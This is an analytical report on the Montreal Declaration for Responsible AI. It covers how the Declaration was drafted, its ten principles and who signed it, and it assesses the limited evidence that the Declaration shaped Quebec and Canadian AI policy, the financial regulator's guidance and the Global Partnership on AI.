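# The Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI: who signed it and what it influenced

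## What is the Montreal Declaration, and who has signed it?

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles that the Université de Montréal, in Quebec, published on 4 December 2018. Any person or organisation may sign it on a public website, and it has no legal force. A team of academics, nearly all from Quebec, wrote it after a year of workshops and consultations. They meant it for anyone who builds AI systems, writes rules for them or wants grounds for objecting to them. Many companies, governments and research groups had already issued ethical principles for AI, and the team surveyed these in one part of its 2018 report.

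### Drafting the text

The project began at a forum on the socially responsible development of AI, which the university held in early November 2017. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and Turing Award winner who became one of the Declaration's authors, was already a prominent voice on the social effects of AI. *The Montréal Declaration* (Bengio, 2018) dates the first draft to 2 November, at the forum. The next day the university launched a process it called co-construction, in which citizens, experts and officials would discuss the draft before the authors revised it. The draft rested on seven values, according to Sharing4Good's web page *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, which repeats the project's own summary. The final text has ten principles.

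The organisers ran 15 deliberative workshops over three months, and more than 500 people took part. Déclaration de Montréal (2018), the project's French-language report, describes further discussions in the meeting rooms of professional bodies, in classrooms and online. The organisers wanted to settle ethical controversies collectively, improve the quality of thinking about responsible AI, and give their proposals more legitimacy than a committee of experts could. Five hundred participants is a good turnout for an exercise of this kind, though small compared with Quebec's population of more than eight million. Any legitimacy the text has therefore comes from the discussion behind it rather than from a vote.

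The launch took place at the Society for Arts and Technology, a Montreal arts centre, in front of about 500 people, by Bengio's account. The launch audience and the 500 workshop participants are separate counts, and neither is a count of signatories.

The Montréal Declaration credits eighteen people. Nine taught or studied at the Université de Montréal, and only one, the philosopher Peter Railton of the University of Michigan, worked outside Quebec. The philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac led the committee that developed the text, and Christophe Abrassart, a professor of design, led the citizen deliberations. The Declaration also credits Joëlle Pineau, a McGill University computer scientist who then directed Facebook's AI laboratory in Montreal.

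### What the principles require

The ten principles cover well-being, autonomy, privacy and intimacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, the inclusion of diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Each consists of a general sentence followed by several numbered clauses. The general sentences are broad enough that few organisations would reject them. The equity principle, for instance, is that AI must contribute to "a just and equitable society".

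Some of the clauses are much more demanding, and a software company that followed them literally would have to change a good deal about how it works. Under the principle of democratic participation, the code of every algorithm, public or private, must always be open to the relevant public authorities for verification. Developers who discover errors, security breaches or unexpected effects must report them to those authorities and to the people affected. Under prudence, AI systems must pass strict reliability and security tests before they reach the market, and authorities must have access to the tests. Under responsibility, a human being must make the final decision wherever a person's life, quality of life or reputation is at stake, if time and circumstances permit, and only human beings may decide to kill.

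The Montreal Declaration leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The reading guide at the front calls the principles general and abstract. They are not ranked, and a reader may give one more weight than another as circumstances require, provided that the overall interpretation is coherent. The declaration describes itself as an orientation document, open to revision as the technology changes. Alongside the principles, the university published eight policy recommendations, including one for a policy on auditing and certifying AI systems.

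### The university, the FRQ and Mila

According to its website, the Declaration is "An initiative of Université de Montréal". The university is its main sponsor and worked with the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), Quebec's public research funding agency. At the launch, Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, said the FRQ needed to attend to the ethical and social sides of AI research as well as the science.

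Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, is the third institution closely connected to the Declaration. Bengio founded it in 1993 as a university laboratory, and in 2017 it became a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill, together with the engineering school Polytechnique Montréal and the business school HEC Montréal. By 2022 it had about 1,000 students and researchers, most of them working on machine learning. On the day of the launch, Mila published a notice, *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which credits the Université de Montréal and the FRQ with the Declaration and says Mila "supports the Declaration and invites all citizens to sign it".

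Mila has since claimed a larger role in the Declaration. On a later page about its work on AI and society, it writes that it "pioneered the responsible AI movement" by creating the Declaration in partnership with the university. The claim has some basis, since Bengio was Mila's scientific director when he helped write the text, but the 2018 notice lists Mila as a supporter, not a creator. Mila also writes on the later page that most of Quebec's AI ecosystem supported the Declaration, but gives no figures. As a signatory, Mila has an interest in the Declaration's reputation.

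### What signing involves

Signing the Declaration is easy. On Université de Montréal's page *I sign the Declaration*, people can sign as individual citizens or on behalf of an organisation or company. The site has a separate public list for each group. An organisation's entry shows the signatory's name and job title, and the organisation's type, mission and address. In Mila's entry, for example, the signatory is the director of AI for Humanity, the institute's programme on the social side of AI.

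The signing page sets no conditions and mentions no vetting of applicants, no duty to report afterwards, and no procedure for removing a signatory that ignores the principles. Signatories can therefore choose how far to follow the demanding clauses about open code and pre-market tests. This was deliberate. Catherine Régis, a law professor at the university and one of the Declaration's authors, explains in Innovating Canada's *How Ethical Frameworks Can Unleash the Full Power of AI* that the principles should accompany an organisation's thinking, not constrain it with rigid requirements. Régis looks to legislation with penalties to provide constraint, and says it would have to develop alongside the ethical framework. The article is a good guide to what the authors intended, but the university paid for it, so it is poor evidence of how well the arrangement works.

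The closest thing to follow-up came in 2022, when the Montréal Declaration (2022) team consulted signatory organisations, authors and partners for a report on the first four years, but did not conduct an audit.

Staff at the university may review entries before publishing them, but if they do, the check is light. The Montréal Declaration's entry for Trent University, in Ontario, shows that a student submitted it and chose "Cooperative" as the university's type. A postdoctoral researcher with an address in British Columbia, across the country from McGill, signed for McGill, and that entry lists the university's mission as "AI ethics researcher", which describes a person. Both signers may have had permission, but the entries don't show it, so it would be unwise to read either as a decision by the university's governing body. Yet McGill is among the 15 or so names that the site displays above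 the full list.

### How many people and organisations

There is no reliable current figure for how many individuals have signed. The best dated figure comes from Abitbol (2021), in slides presented for the Université de Montréal's innovation unit, inven_T, at an Italian-Canadian forum on AI. The slides list 2,369 citizens and 198 organisations as of 19 November 2021. The article with Régis gives more than 2,200 individuals and 200 organisations. It is undated, but it says co-construction began "five years ago", which suggests about 2022. The two sources are compatible if "more than 2,200" is a loose rounding. The slides come from the university, which also sponsored the article.

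The figures for individual signatories don't identify them either. The well-known people associated with the Declaration, most notably Bengio, wrote it, which is different from signing it as citizens.

The record for organisations is better because the site publishes a running total. The total was 198 in November 2021 and 306 in 2026, and an earlier, undated copy of the list has 277 entries. Organisations therefore signed at an average rate of about 66 a year in the first three years and between 20 and 30 a year after that. They are still signing, but at less than half the earlier rate, during years in which public interest in AI grew sharply.

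Translation is another rough measure of reach. The 2021 slides list nine languages, and the website now has ten: French, English, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Arabic, German, Chinese, Portuguese and Japanese. The translations are evidence of the university's ambitions abroad more than of its readership there, since putting a translation online costs little and no figures show who used them.

The versions also differ in places. The English booklet, Montréal Declaration (2018), calls the eighth principle "caution", while the website calls it "prudence". More seriously, the English web page repeats one clause of the autonomy principle and omits another, found in the French text, that bars public institutions from using AI to promote or disfavour any conception of the good life. The page also lacks the preamble paragraph that connects the principles with internationally recognised human rights.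 These look like copying errors, but the missing clause is one of the few that single out public institutions, and a public body that signed after reading only the English page would not have seen it.

### Which organisations

The signatories displayed most prominently on the declaration's site are mainly Montreal institutions. The Montréal Declaration's *The organizations and companies that signed the declaration* opens with the City of Montreal, Mila, the data-science consortium IVADO, the university hospital CHUM and Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF). Several universities and colleges follow, along with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute and Imagia, a company that applies AI to medicine. The French business school SKEMA and the AI hub of Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico are the only two displayed signatories from abroad.

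Further down, the list is more varied. It includes Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, and the National Research Council, the Canadian government's research organisation. Start-ups are common, among them Aifred Health, which works on mental health care, and BrainBox AI, which works on the energy use of buildings. Alloprof, which helps Quebec schoolchildren with their homework, has also signed. So have several of Quebec's professional orders, the bodies that regulate professions under provincial law. The list includes the orders of notaries, human-resources advisers and physiotherapists, and an earlier copy also has those of land surveyors and medical technologists. Bretel (2023) interviewed about ten signatories for *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, found a similar mixture, and concluded that many had signed despite having only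 a distant link with computing.

Three pages of the 2026 list contain 75 of its 306 entries, with no overlap. Two are from the English site of the Montréal Declaration, and the third is *Les organismes et entreprises signataires de la Déclaration*, from the French site, Déclaration de Montréal. Fifty of the 75 are Canadian, counting SyncStats, a company that gave its country as "Montréal". The table sorts the 75 by the type each organisation chose for itself, after merging the French and English labels.

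| Type, as the organisation described itself | Canada | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Non-profit organisation | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Professional order | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Government body | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperative | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Association | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Left blank | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 50 | 25 | 75 |

Nine of the 25 foreign entries are French. Three come from the United States, two each from Belgium, Morocco and Benin, and one each from Germany, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Spain, Switzerland, Tanzania and the United Kingdom. So 16 of the 25 come from countries where French is an official or widely used language. Outside Canada, the Declaration seems to have spread mostly through French-speaking networks.

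The two-thirds share of Canadian entries can't be assumed to hold for all 306, because the sample is not random. Each page is a block of 25 neighbouring entries, and the number of Canadian entries varies widely, with 18 on one page, 19 on another and 13 on the third. The count does support the looser claim that Canadian organisations and private companies are both heavily represented.

The categories on the Montréal Declaration's list are unreliable. Collège Ahuntsic is labelled a "government institution" and the Cégep du Vieux Montréal "other", although both are public colleges in Montreal. CHUM, one of the largest hospitals in Quebec, has no category. The earlier copy of the list mislabels the Quebec Liberal Party as a government institution. It also has separate entries for "Prologue.AI" and "Prologue AI", both listed as private companies in Canada. These are almost certainly the same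 company, so the total of 277 was probably a little too high. It is unclear how many such duplicates remain among the 306.

Some entries are hard to take as institutional commitments. One, from Morocco, is just the word "Prof". Another is the "Embassy of the Republic of Užupis to Munich". Užupis is a district of Vilnius whose artists declared it an independent republic on April Fools' Day in 1997. Several more appear to be the businesses of one or two people, such as a translator or an independent consultant. Each of these entries adds as much to the total of 306 as the City of Montreal does, so the total is a weak measure of institutional support.

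### Who is missing

No large AI developer, such as Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, appears on the three pages from 2026, on the surviving page of the earlier copy or among the names on display. Together these sources cover roughly a third of the list, so one could be further down, though the university would have had every reason to display the name of a company that large. Facebook's connection is through Pineau, who helped write the text while running the company's Montreal laboratory. Her role is some evidence that people inside a large developer took part in the discussion, but not that their employer accepted the result. The large developers' absence from these sources is awkward because Bengio, explaining in 2018 why the Declaration mattered, gave Facebook and Google as examples of large companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars to buy AI firms and build up expertise in-house.

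Neither the government of Quebec nor the government of Canada appears in the same entries, although the Declaration is expressly addressed to political leaders, elected or appointed, as well as to companies and citizens. Some arm's-length public bodies did sign, including the AMF and the Commission d'accès à l'information in Quebec and the National Research Council at the federal level. Their signatures do not commit any minister or department, but they bring the Declaration to the attention of officials who regulate finance and personal data and advise on the rules in both fields.

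## Did the Declaration shape AI policy in Quebec and Canada?

The Declaration had a documented influence on a few Quebec institutions, above all the financial regulator and the research network Obvia. There is much less evidence that it shaped legislation. In federal policy, its authors' involvement is easier to trace than the influence of its text.

### A test for influence

Four kinds of evidence could connect a policy with the Declaration: the policy document cites it, the same people wrote both, the officials responsible said they drew on it, or the wording is similar. Similar wording is weak evidence, because most other sets of AI principles also mention fairness, privacy and accountability, and an official could have written much the same list without having heard of the Declaration.

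A policy document that cites the Declaration may not follow it, since an official can praise a respected text in a preface and then ignore it. It is harder to tell whether the policy would have been different without the Declaration. Only the AMF's work is documented well enough to trace the principles one by one.

### The founding of Obvia

An official statement from the time links Obvia, an observatory on the social effects of AI, to the Declaration. On 27 March 2018, the FRQ and the Université de Montréal held a workshop to plan the observatory. Nearly 100 people from Quebec's universities, government departments, civil society and AI sector attended. Gouvernement du Québec's *Québec lays the groundwork for a world observatory on the social impacts* (2018) describes the workshop as a follow-up to the November 2017 forum that "builds on the drafting" of the Declaration.

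The workshop took place eight months before the final text appeared, so Obvia grew out of the drafting process rather than the ten principles. The FRQ supported both projects, which gave it a reason to present them as connected. It might well have funded a similar network without the Declaration. At the workshop, Marie-Josée Hébert, a vice-rector of the Université de Montréal, argued that AI needed support from the humanities and social sciences, an argument that doesn't depend on the Declaration.

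The FRQ still refers to the Declaration. *Action IA* (2024), the record of an industry day that Obvia organised, reports that Marie-Pierre Cossette of the FRQ cited the Declaration as an example of the founding principles that researchers establish with AI users.

### Quebec's rules for its own use of AI

The Declaration's link to Quebec's strategy for AI in public administration is unproven. Ministers Sonia LeBel and Éric Caire launched the strategy on 30 June 2021, and the announcement presents AI as a tool for optimising and modernising government (Gouvernement du Québec, 2021). In their forewords to the *Stratégie d'intégration de l'intelligence artificielle dans l'administration publique 2021-2026* (Gouvernement du Québec, 2021), LeBel hopes to make Quebec a model for AI in the public sector, and Caire writes of faster and more accessible services. The ministers could have held both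 aims without the Declaration.

People who studied the strategy treated the Declaration as a standard reference. In a student report for Quebec's school of public administration, Silvestre Pinheiro (2022) compared national AI strategies and gave the Declaration its own fact sheet, next to those for UNESCO and the European Commission. In a 2021 cabinet memorandum, the Gouvernement du Québec also called the ethical side of technological development one of the strengths of Quebec's AI sector. The Declaration probably helped build that reputation for ethics, which is different from shaping policy.

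In 2024 the government issued a statement of principles for the use of AI by public bodies. It has ten principles, as the Declaration does, and both lists include equity, responsibility and sustainability. The government's list also has headings for security, efficiency and staff competence, which the Declaration's list lacks, but none for solidarity or democratic participation. The overlap is in wording, and the matching number of principles is probably a coincidence.

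The same goes for the measures in the Quebec government's *Synthèse des mesures clés 2024-2026*. The government planned to make public bodies disclose their use of AI in services, give them tools to assess the environmental impact of AI projects, and study what legal framework AI needs. Supporters of the Declaration would welcome these measures, but so would supporters of most other ethical frameworks.

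The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, a government advisory body, led a collective reflection on governing AI in 2023. Its report, *Prêt pour l'IA*, published in February 2024, recommended a framework law. The Conseil's *Dossier thématique no 3* (2024) covers the group that considered the state's own use of AI. The group held workshops and discussion groups, summarised them with help from the consulting firm Aviseo, and presented its work at a public forum. This method resembles the Declaration's co-construction, but many governments hold workshops before writing a report. The AMF, which signed the Declaration, also contributed. Neither the similar method nor the AMF's involvement shows that the recommendations came from the Declaration.

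### Automated decisions under Law 25

Law 25, the privacy reform that Quebec adopted in September 2021, contains the binding rule closest to a clause of the Declaration. An organisation that uses personal information to make a decision entirely automatically must tell the person concerned. If the person asks, it must also give the reasons and the "principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. The person must be able to present observations to an employee who can review the decision. These duties have applied to companies and public bodies since September 2023.

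Similarly, under the Declaration, decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation must be justifiable, and justifying them means disclosing "the most important factors and parameters". The resemblance is striking, particularly because the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a different phrase, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Someone who worked on the bill may have read the Declaration.

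The GDPR is still the more likely model for Quebec's reform. It already had rules for decisions made solely by automated means, including a right to human intervention, and the reform follows it in many other respects. The Quebec statute does not cite the Declaration, but statutes rarely cite texts of this kind. Without a statement from someone who drafted the law, a phrase shared with the Declaration only suggests influence.

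Law 25 is also narrower than the Declaration. Its rule on automated decisions applies only when no human takes part, so a company can avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. The law also lacks the Declaration's requirement that a human make the final decision when someone's quality of life is at stake.

### The financial regulator

The AMF, Quebec's financial regulator, is the best-documented case of the Declaration's influence. In November 2021 it signed the Declaration and published ten recommendations on AI in finance, three for itself and seven for the industry. It had commissioned them from Algora Lab, a laboratory of the Université de Montréal and Mila, where Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the Declaration's lead author, led the research. The AMF's press release says the recommendations "build on an interpretation of the principles" for the financial sector (AMF, 2021).

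Dilhac's team also reused the Declaration's method, holding workshops with financial consumers and using their concerns in the report. The project's own website, Montréal Declaration Responsible AI, describes two years of work in partnership with Obvia, the research centre CIRANO and Polytechnique Montréal. But once the AMF had hired the Declaration's lead author, it was almost certain to receive a report that relied on the Declaration, so the choice of author is better evidence of the regulator's sympathies than the report's citations are.

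The AMF promised little at this stage. Louis Morisset, then its chief executive, encouraged firms to consider the recommendations and pledged that the AMF would do the same in its own digital transformation. The AMF's *AI in the financial sector* later described the signature as a clear statement of the regulator's "interest in the responsible use" of AI, which is much weaker than a commitment to follow the Declaration's ten principles.

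The AMF then published a discussion paper, *Meilleures pratiques pour l'utilisation responsable de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2024), which proposed 30 best practices but created no new obligations. The AMF wrote that publishing the paper and discussing it with the industry answered the recommendations addressed to it in 2021. By then the Declaration was one source among many, listed in a long bibliography with publications from the Bank of England and the European Parliament. The AMF attributed the practices to ethical principles and proposed rules from various jurisdictions.

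Some of the recommendations were nonetheless demanding. Firms should consult consumers, including vulnerable groups, before deploying a system that could seriously affect them. An employee should review each automated decision that counts against a consumer's application for a financial product. Firms should also let auditors and regulators see the code and training data, much as the Declaration requires under its democratic participation principle.

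The AMF published the final guideline in its *Bulletin de l'Autorité des marchés financiers* (2026) after a public consultation from July to November 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. The AMF cites the OECD's AI principles and an international paper on insurance supervision as the guideline's basis, and does not mention the Declaration in it. The table traces each principle by comparing content, because the AMF did not present either document as a clause-by-clause application of the Declaration.

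| Principle in the Montréal Declaration | AMF discussion paper, 2024 | AMF guideline, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Use AI in consumers' best interests | Treat clients fairly |
| Autonomy | Obtain consent to automated decisions and offer alternatives | Tell clients when they are dealing with AI and give them access to a person on request |
| Privacy | Limit data collection, surveillance and inferences | Consider privacy when choosing a system |
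| Solidarity | No direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |
| Democratic participation | Consult consumers, explain decisions, open code to auditors and regulators | Explain decisions to clients |
| Equity | Test results for unfair treatment | List prohibited factors, monitor and correct bias |
| Diversity | Build diverse teams | No equivalent |
| Prudence | Assess impact, test before use, install a circuit breaker | Give each system a risk rating, validate and monitor it |
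| Responsibility | Keep the firm responsible and have staff review adverse decisions | Make one senior manager accountable for all AI systems |
| Sustainable development | Measure and limit the carbon footprint | No equivalent |

The parts that survived are mostly those a financial supervisor would want anyway. The guidance on equity has, if anything, become more precise, because each firm should now list the variables a given system may not use. The references to consumer consultation, diverse teams and carbon footprint are gone. Human review of adverse decisions now appears only as one example of a constraint a firm might place on a high-risk system it lacks information about. The AMF also merged the OECD's principle on inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being into another principle, and the new heading mentions neither sustainability nor well-being.

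The guideline sets out expectations rather than legal requirements, and the AMF says firms should adapt them to their size, complexity and risks. But the AMF issued it under its statutory powers over the firms it supervises, so they have good reason to take it more seriously than the 2024 paper. It covers insurers, financial cooperatives, trust companies and deposit institutions, but not the brokers, advisers and fund managers whom the AMF also addressed in 2024.

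The AMF would probably have issued a similar guideline without the Declaration. The federal financial supervisor has also brought AI models into its own guideline on model risk, which takes effect in 2027 (Décary-Kostiw, Morisset and Godbout, 2026, *Quebec's AMF Issues Guideline on the Use of AI for Financial Institutions*). The Declaration's influence on the AMF was strong in 2021 and still traceable in 2024. The 2026 guideline followed the AMF's work from those years, but there is no other documented sign of the Declaration's influence on it.

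### The health ministry's guide

The health ministry gives the Declaration its warmest official praise. In the preface to *Premières réflexions en intelligence artificielle responsable pour les non-spécialistes en intelligence artificielle*, a guide for health and social services staff, Rogers and Oliveira (2024) write that Quebec has been a leader in defining responsible AI since the Declaration. They single out the democratic way it was drafted. The guide's premise, they write, is that people from many professions should help put the text into practice because people from many professions helped create it.

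The ten principles then play almost no part in it. Rogers and Oliveira take their four headings for the risks of AI (technical aspects, moral dilemmas, the sociotechnical context and normative frameworks) from a framework for teaching AI ethics that Bruneault and colleagues published in 2022. The recommended ways of thinking also come mainly from that framework. Support staff, for example, learn to ask whether the training data represents the service's clients and what happens if the system is unavailable.

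A citation and the ministry's own statement document this influence, but it comes from the drafting process. The Declaration gave the ministry a reason to involve non-specialists, while nearly everything they are asked to consider comes from another text. The guide imposes no obligations.

### Federal policy

The federal government's main binding instrument, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, took effect on 1 April 2019, less than four months after the Declaration's launch. It requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places each automated system at one of four levels. Requirements increase with the level, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision, which resembles the Declaration's clause on human responsibility.

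The only evidence that the Declaration influenced the directive is that their content is similar and their dates are close. The directive does not cite the Declaration, and federal officials were already circulating versions of the assessment in 2018, before the final Declaration appeared, though they could have read the 2017 draft. Canadian administrative law is a simpler explanation for much of the directive, since it had long required public bodies to give people notice, reasons and a way to challenge decisions.

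The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have gone further by requiring companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with penalties for violations. The bill did not cite the Declaration either, and it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who had co-chaired the federal government's advisory council on AI, urged a parliamentary committee in 2024 to legislate quickly. This is evidence of his standing in Ottawa, which rests on much more than the Declaration.

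In September 2023, while the bill was before Parliament, the government published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. Companies that sign it commit to safety, accountability, transparency, fairness, human oversight and robustness. The code does not cite the Declaration and has no counterpart to its principles of solidarity and democratic participation. Like the Declaration, it depends on companies choosing to sign and comply.

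The Declaration's firmest federal connection is in public consultation. Dilhac co-chaired a working group on public awareness that reported to the advisory council. *Apprendre ensemble pour une intelligence artificielle responsable* (2022), a report from the federal industry department (ISDE), describes 19 online workshops run in partnership with Algora Lab and the research organisation CIFAR. The 437 participants, 149 of them secondary school students, discussed hypothetical uses of AI using a guide that Algora Lab had written. Some of the people behind the Declaration's co-construction had thus brought a similar method to the whole country. The working group advised on public awareness and trust but had no power to make rules.

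Parliamentarians also heard about the Declaration directly. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Dilhac told the House of Commons ethics committee that its members had asked for a presentation on the text. The invitation is good evidence that the Declaration was well known in Ottawa, but not that the committee acted on it.

More recent federal strategies have a different emphasis, and any link with the Declaration is unproven. The Government of Canada's *Le Canada lance la toute première stratégie en matière d'intelligence artificielle* announced a 2025 strategy for the federal public service, which the government intends to update every two years. In the national strategy that followed, *Stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle du Canada*, AI minister Evan Solomon promises safe, reliable and sovereign AI. Sovereignty here means national control over the technology, which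 is not one of the Declaration's ten principles.

The consultation for the national strategy was very different from co-construction. The government gave the public 30 days, in what it called a "national sprint". In the *Lettre ouverte au ministre de l'Intelligence artificielle et de l'Innovation numérique* (2025), academics and civil society groups refused to take part and demanded a later deadline, a more representative task force and a less biased survey. None of these demands invokes the Declaration, though the letter was an obvious place to do so if the Declaration had established a norm for public participation in Canadian AI policy.

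### The OECD and European law

Other sources explain much of this policy at least as well as the Declaration does. Canada endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and a regulator can cite an agreement between governments more easily than a text from one university. For example, the AMF took its definition of an AI system from Bill C-27 in 2024, then used the OECD's in 2026, after the bill had died. European law had a similar advantage for privacy, because the GDPR offered tested legal language and Quebec companies with European customers already had to follow it.

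Antoine Congost, who used to work on putting the Declaration into practice, said at the industry day recorded in *Action IA* that future regulations repeat most of its concepts. He is probably right about the overlap, but it would exist even if lawmakers had relied entirely on the OECD. The Declaration may have reached Canadian policy indirectly, by first influencing the international principles that Canadian officials later cited. Showing this would require evidence from the international negotiations.

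## Did it lead to the Global Partnership on AI?

The Declaration probably did not lead to the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental partnership on responsible AI that Canada, France and 13 other founding members launched in June 2020. The GPAI grew out of an agreement between the Canadian and French governments, and its founding documents do not mention the Declaration. Several of the Declaration's authors later worked for the GPAI, but there is no sign that their text inspired it. The Declaration's best-documented international effect was at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, where Algora Lab used the Declaration's method to run part of a worldwide consultation.

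### From a bilateral statement to the GPAI

The timing makes some influence possible. Canada and France signed their first statement on AI seven months after the draft Declaration came out and six months before the final version. Officials could therefore have read the draft's seven values before signing, but not the final version's ten principles.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2017 | First draft of the Declaration |
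| 28 March 2018 | G7 innovation ministers adopt a statement on AI in Montreal |
| 7 June 2018 | Canada and France call for an international study group on AI |
| 4 December 2018 | Final Declaration |
| By 7 December 2018 | Canada and France announce a mandate for the International Panel on AI |
| 16 May 2019 | Canada and France publish a draft declaration of the panel's values |
| 22 May 2019 | The OECD adopts its AI principles |
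| 15 June 2020 | Fifteen founding members launch the GPAI |
| July 2024 | The GPAI joins the OECD's work on AI |

In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the two governments proposed a group of experts from government, science, industry and civil society. That June, they gave a task force until the end of the year to report on how to set it up. In December, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and a French minister announced the group's name, the International Panel on AI (IPAI), and its proposed mandate at a G7 conference in Montreal. McIntyre (2018) reported the news in *Canada and France plan an international panel for ethical AI* on 7 December, three days after the Declaration's launch in the same city. The two events may be linked, but the year-end deadline and Canada's G7 presidency that year could also explain the timing.

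The panel became the GPAI with little change in its backers. The Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) lists expressions of interest from Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union. All seven were among the GPAI's founding members a year later. The governments had planned to launch the panel at the 2019 G7 summit in Biarritz, so the project was late when it launched as the GPAI.

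### The founding documents

The Declaration does not appear in the Canada–France statement of June 2018, the panel's mandate, its draft declaration or the GPAI's founding statement. It is also absent from the *Vision commune de Charlevoix sur l'avenir de l'intelligence artificielle*, the twelve commitments on AI that the G7 leaders made under Canada's presidency. The Canada–France statement does reaffirm a text adopted in Montreal, but that text is the G7 innovation ministers' statement of March 2018.

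Governments tend to cite other governments, so an omission from a diplomatic text is weak evidence on its own. The omission from the mandate is stronger evidence. According to the text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, the panel would draw on work under way "domestically and internationally", with the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations given as examples. A new set of principles from Montreal would have fitted well in that sentence. The mandate overlaps with the Declaration only in wording. Its illustrative themes include "Equity, Responsibility and Public Good", and equity and responsibility are both principles in the Declaration.

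Officials evidently worked from their own earlier texts. In June 2018 Canada and France said they wanted AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". The same list appears almost word for word in the December mandate, the May 2019 announcement and the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Two of the list's five items, innovation and economic growth, are not among the Declaration's principles.

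By 2020 GPAI's values had another source as well, the OECD's Recommendation on AI, adopted the year before. The founding members committed themselves to human rights and democratic values as the Recommendation set them out. GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) then made support for the OECD's principles a condition of membership. They also ruled out developing "high-level AI norms or policy", since GPAI's job was to apply principles its members had already accepted. This left little room for a second set of principles, however well connected its authors were.

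### The panel's values and the ten principles

The May 2019 draft of the *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* lists ten shared values. They overlap with the Montreal Declaration on well-being, diversity, sustainable development and accountability. The draft also covers privacy and the fair sharing of benefits, under other headings. Both texts include a warning to interpret the items together and allow for revision as the technology changes.

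The panel's draft has no counterpart to the principles of autonomy and solidarity, or to the prudence principle's requirement for strict tests before a system reaches the market. It adds innovation, economic growth and scientific collaboration, and includes the free market among the democratic values participants should protect. Industry ministers led the project for Canada, so these additions are to be expected.

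Even the shared headings can mean different things. In the Montréal Declaration, sustainable development means "strong environmental sustainability of the planet", while for the panel it meant the United Nations' 2030 development goals, with particular attention to developing countries and gender equality.

The difference over source code is larger. The Declaration would open all code to public authorities, while the panel's draft only encouraged investment in open-source software "wherever possible". In the Charlevoix vision, the G7 leaders promised to act against discriminatory trade practices, such as forced disclosure of source code. They were concerned with trade rather than inspection by a regulator, but it is hard to see the Declaration's influence in a text that treats disclosure mainly as a threat to intellectual property.

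### People and institutions in common

The links between the Declaration and the GPAI are easiest to document in the GPAI's working group on responsible AI. The Future Society's *Areas for Future Action in Responsible AI*, a report for the GPAI's first plenary in December 2020, lists Yoshua Bengio as the group's co-chair, Catherine Régis as a member of its steering committee and Marc-Antoine Dilhac as an observer. All three co-wrote the Declaration. They joined after governments had created the partnership, so their roles are evidence of influence within the GPAI but don't show that they helped found it.

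The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, catalogued 214 initiatives for the group and analysed 30 of them in detail, including the Declaration. It praised the public deliberation behind the text and noted that the organisers still needed to attract signatories from outside Canada. As of October 2020, 1,932 citizens and 108 organisations had signed. The Future Society worked independently of the group but consulted its members throughout, and they left more than 400 comments on its online documents. The Declaration's selection is modest recognition, because it was one of 30 initiatives chosen and three of its authors could take part in the process.

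The same report is better evidence for the OECD's influence. The Future Society describes the OECD principles as linked to the GPAI "by design", and assessed other initiatives partly by their alignment with those principles. It judged the Declaration "perfectly aligned" with them, which is generous given the clauses on code and human decisions. If shared personnel counted as proof of origin, the case for the OECD would also be stronger. Jack Clark, Osamu Sudo and Adam Murray belonged to both the OECD's expert group and the GPAI's working group, and Nicolas Miailhe, who directed research for the report, had been in the OECD group too.

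Montreal is also linked to the GPAI through the partnership's expert centre there, known by its French initials as CEIMIA. CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activité*, which covers the period to March 2024, describes its support for the working groups on responsible AI and data governance. By then, fourteen Canadian experts had served in the GPAI, seven of them from Quebec. Lyse Langlois, the director of Obvia, was the centre's treasurer. The centre credits the partnership's founding to the leadership of Canada and France. It had a reason to claim local origins instead, because one of its official objectives is to promote Quebec's expertise in responsible AI.

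The founding members created two centres, one in each of the countries that had proposed the panel. Montreal was an obvious Canadian location because it already had Mila and a large community of AI researchers, so the Declaration isn't needed to explain the choice. Mila's part in the founding is unclear because the founding texts don't name it. Its clearest connection with the GPAI is Bengio.

### Diplomacy and research money

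Ordinary diplomacy explains most of how the partnership came about. Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron announced the 2018 statement during a visit, as part of a wider package that included a transatlantic investment fund of just over $120 million, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister announces even closer collaboration with France* (2018). Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, which gave them two consecutive years to recruit other governments.

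Both countries had also just put a lot of money into AI. In its March 2017 budget, months before the first draft of the Declaration, Canada announced a $125 million strategy to attract and train researchers. Macron presented a €1.5 billion French strategy on 29 March 2018, the day after the G7 ministers met in Montreal. Governments that spend this much on AI have their own reasons to want a say in international policy.

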